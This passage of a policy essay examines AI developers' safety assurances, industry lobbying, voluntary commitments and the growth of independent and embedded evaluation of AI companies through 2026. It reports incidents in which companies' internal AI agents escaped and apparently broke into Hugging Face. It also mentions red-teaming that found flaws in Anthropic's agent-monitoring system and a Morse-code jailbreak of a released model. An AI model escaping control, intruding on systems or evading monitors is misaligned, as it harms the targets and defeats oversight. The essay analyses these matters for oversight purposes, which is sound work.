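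The government took NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, which required no action, but seems to have taken only part of its advice about monitoring, which required staff, money and sustained attention. This is the most plausible way in which a null result reduced scrutiny. RAND's finding made waiting look reasonable on the assumption that somebody would keep watch, which turned out to be only partly true. But the assurances did not cause the monitoring to lapse. The change of president explains that better, since the new administration had its own reasons for wanting less oversight.

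### Lobbying, China and federal rules

Industry can influence policy without producing any evidence about its models. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 experts how AI companies shape regulation. The number of interviews in which each channel came up was:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
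| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

A no-uplift finding could work through several of these channels, most obviously by managing information and influencing academics. Casper and colleagues argue that companies' reach into academic AI research goes well beyond the papers their own staff write. The one study Lofgren cited on the evidence of harm when opposing SB 1047 had some industry co-authors, though they wrote in a personal capacity. But the experts most often named agenda-setting and advocacy, which don't require test results. The counts also reflect only what 17 people thought worth mentioning, not how much any channel changed a decision.

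Tran and colleagues looked for evidence of influence in companies' submissions to regulators. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests for comment or proposed rules about AI. After they removed short submissions, mass mailings and unreadable files, 2,664 comments remained. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand.

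Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other group except individuals, which suggests they were not winning arguments by flooding officials with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. University commenters cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. A typical business comment cited far more websites than research, government documents or laws.

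Trade associations were a partial exception. They cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses and government documents at about twice the rate, but they cited research no more often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and the associations representing them may divide the work. The letters against SB 1047 were similar in that they included economic estimates and case law.

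The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work most often, because an earlier study of public health comments had found that industry did so. But about half of business comments contained a self-citation, which was not reliably different from other groups. Just 38 organisations made 55% of the self-citations, and 13 of these were civil society groups. Among research articles, universities cited their own work 40% of the time, against 16% for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was preprints, meaning papers that had not yet been through peer review, against 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their own table contradicts this. The table supports the narrower claim that the company research which reaches regulators is less likely than university research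 to have had independent review.

This is decent evidence that developers didn't capture regulators through written technical claims, but it doesn't show that they had no influence. Citation counts don't show whether officials believed a comment, and a confident sentence with no source may persuade someone who already trusts the company. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, none of which their data cover.

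Competition with China and a preference for federal rules are also good rival explanations. OpenAI made both arguments in 2024, and it still wanted federal rules in September 2026, when it was describing its own models as dangerous. Its preference for federal rules therefore can't have depended on a belief that the models were safe, though in 2024 that belief may have made it easier to accept that the federal government was doing nothing.

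### Do voluntary measures head off laws?

A developer is more likely to avoid regulation through voluntary promises than through a test result, and researchers have studied such promises in other industries. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments in which they described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

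This fits the AI case in some ways, since OpenAI used the 2023 White House commitments as an argument against SB 1047. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted, not what a legislature did, and the companies in them promised to pollute less. In a safety framework, a developer promises to take precautions if a model becomes dangerous. That may reassure people less, or more if they think models are nowhere near that point.

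Voluntary action can also increase public support for a law requiring the same change. Two survey studies of practices such as cage-free farming and sustainable forestry found this effect when companies announced a change, although it depended on people's politics. People may infer from the announcement that a problem exists and that fixing it is affordable. Senator Wiener made that argument for SB 1047 when he said it would mainly require companies to do what they had already promised. Legislators passed the bill by large margins, so the 2023 commitments evidently didn't dissuade most of them.

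*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models how regulators, companies and activists respond to one another. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. For example, suppose an industry causes 100 units of harm a year, and a law would cut that to 40 but cost the equivalent of 30 to pass and enforce. Society would bear 70 with the law, so the law is worth having only if the harm without it is above 70. A company that wants to avoid the law can therefore cut the harm to 69 and stop there, which leaves society slightly better off than it would have been with the law.

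But if lawmakers in this example can't check the cut, companies could say they have reduced the harm to 69 when it is really 95. Lawmakers would still not act, and society would be 25 units worse off than with the law.

A no-uplift finding changes what lawmakers believe the harm to be without reducing the harm. Suppose a law that would prevent the harm costs 70. If the harm was never above 70, the finding saves everyone from a wasteful law. If the harm is really 100 and a small trial makes it look like 60, the finding leaves society 30 worse off. A company's finding can therefore be useful or damaging, depending on whether it is true, and lawmakers can tell which only if somebody independent can check it.

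Even checking whether companies keep their promises is hard work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on each, which required 480 judgements. The paper warns that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The scoring used only public information up to the end of 2024, so a company that did careful work without disclosing it would have scored badly. That is a reasonable choice, since outsiders can't give credit for work they can't see, but it means the scores partly measure openness.

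### Could outsiders check an assurance?

In January 2026, outsiders usually couldn't check much more than a determined customer could. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a review of independent assessment at leading AI companies, describes access as mostly "public-level", with limited trials of deeper access. It lists a few government agencies and a small number of private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. It also says that evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they evaluate. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome result may therefore worry about losing access, even if the company never threatens to withdraw it.

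Developers' own policies give them a lot of discretion over outside testing. Anthropic says it will use external parties for its evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with them "when available and feasible". Neither phrase commits the company to letting outsiders test a particular model.

Evaluators had better access than RAND had in 2023, though. Some could test models before release, or versions without the usual refusals, and METR examined models that a company was using only internally. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows what independent testing can achieve when developers cooperate. Its null result came from people outside the companies, and it is worth more as an assurance than any the developers gave in 2024.

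Most outsiders have to rely on what developers write in their system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, says that research suggests these tests have substantial limitations, and that developers' reports often fail to convey the limitations or how much uncertainty they create. Meta's brief account of its Llama 3 trial, for example, leaves out the uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also criticizes reporting results only for a model with its safeguards in place, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around them. This matters a great deal for open-weight models.

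Better reports would help, but even a complete report can describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published test results into a common format and scores only how completely they are documented, warns that developers may present a high score as proof of good testing. A developer could get a top score by disclosing everything about a ten-person trial that revealed almost nothing about uplift. The project also doesn't judge whether a result is good enough for safety, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

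Current tests limit what anybody can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that they are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It gives the example of a system that reliably provided bomb-building instructions if the user asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release, and an outside tester with full access could have missed it as easily as the developer did. Independent testing mainly removes the developer's conflict of interest and doesn't fix weak test methods.

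Outsiders have disagreed with developers in several cases, usually about what a result meant. Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's statistical correction, and the RAND researchers took a less reassuring view of Llama 3.1 405B. In another case, SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's altered gpt-oss broadly matched the company's own. Nobody has yet repeated a developer's uplift trial on the same model with enough people to confirm or overturn the result, so these cases can't establish how often the developers were right.

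### How scrutiny grew in 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a step beyond testing a model from outside. Independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee, including to internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work at the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat processing.

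METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise was small but striking, because Anthropic had presumably thought the system was better than it was. In the following months, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

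By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, the kind of duty that California had dropped. The audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, including the duty to publish a safety framework. That would catch a company that ignored its own framework, but it may not catch one whose framework allows weak tests. The EU's code of practice goes further in one respect, because it usually calls for outside evaluators to test the models themselves.

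The order of events gives some idea of what drove the change:

| Step | What came before it |
|---|---|
| SB 53, September 2025 | Developers' own warnings, which the governor's working group cited |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | A pilot, not a response to a particular incident |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Commitments to embedded evaluators, by September 2026 | The attack and other escapes by companies' internal agents |
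| OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, September 2026 | Several incidents and a rise in model capabilities |

Three of the five steps followed incidents, though that doesn't prove the incidents caused them. Amodei gave a broader reason, that embedded evaluators are key to verifying that developers follow their stated practices. Still, OpenAI let investigators in because of a specific break-in, and it is hard to believe that the chief executives would have moved so quickly without it. Published test results seem to have mattered most in 2025, when they helped produce a disclosure law, while the stronger measures mostly followed incidents.

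Uplift trials don't measure the danger of agents that act on their own, and the new scrutiny has followed the incidents. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine at least how a company monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would like assessments to cover more over time, but their minimum does not include testing how much a model helps novices with biological weapons.

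An agent's escape is also easier to learn from than a model's help to an attacker. OpenAI's agents left logs, the company they broke into could report it, and nobody died. A biological attack might be the first public sign that an earlier assurance had been wrong. If scrutiny grows mainly in response to incidents, it will come latest for the risks where mistakes do the most harm.

The commitments of 2026 could also weaken the case for legislation, as voluntary environmental programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, particularly if every large developer joins. So far, though, OpenAI has reversed its approach of 2024, asking for a law in the same month that it promised to admit evaluators. The terms of the promise matter more than whether it is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep control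 of what they write. Companies could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and would have to give evaluators their reasons for refusing any request for access. Serious unresolved problems would go first to the company's board and eventually to the government.

A developer could meet all of those terms within the minimum scope and still publish a finding of "no material uplift" that nobody outside the company had checked.
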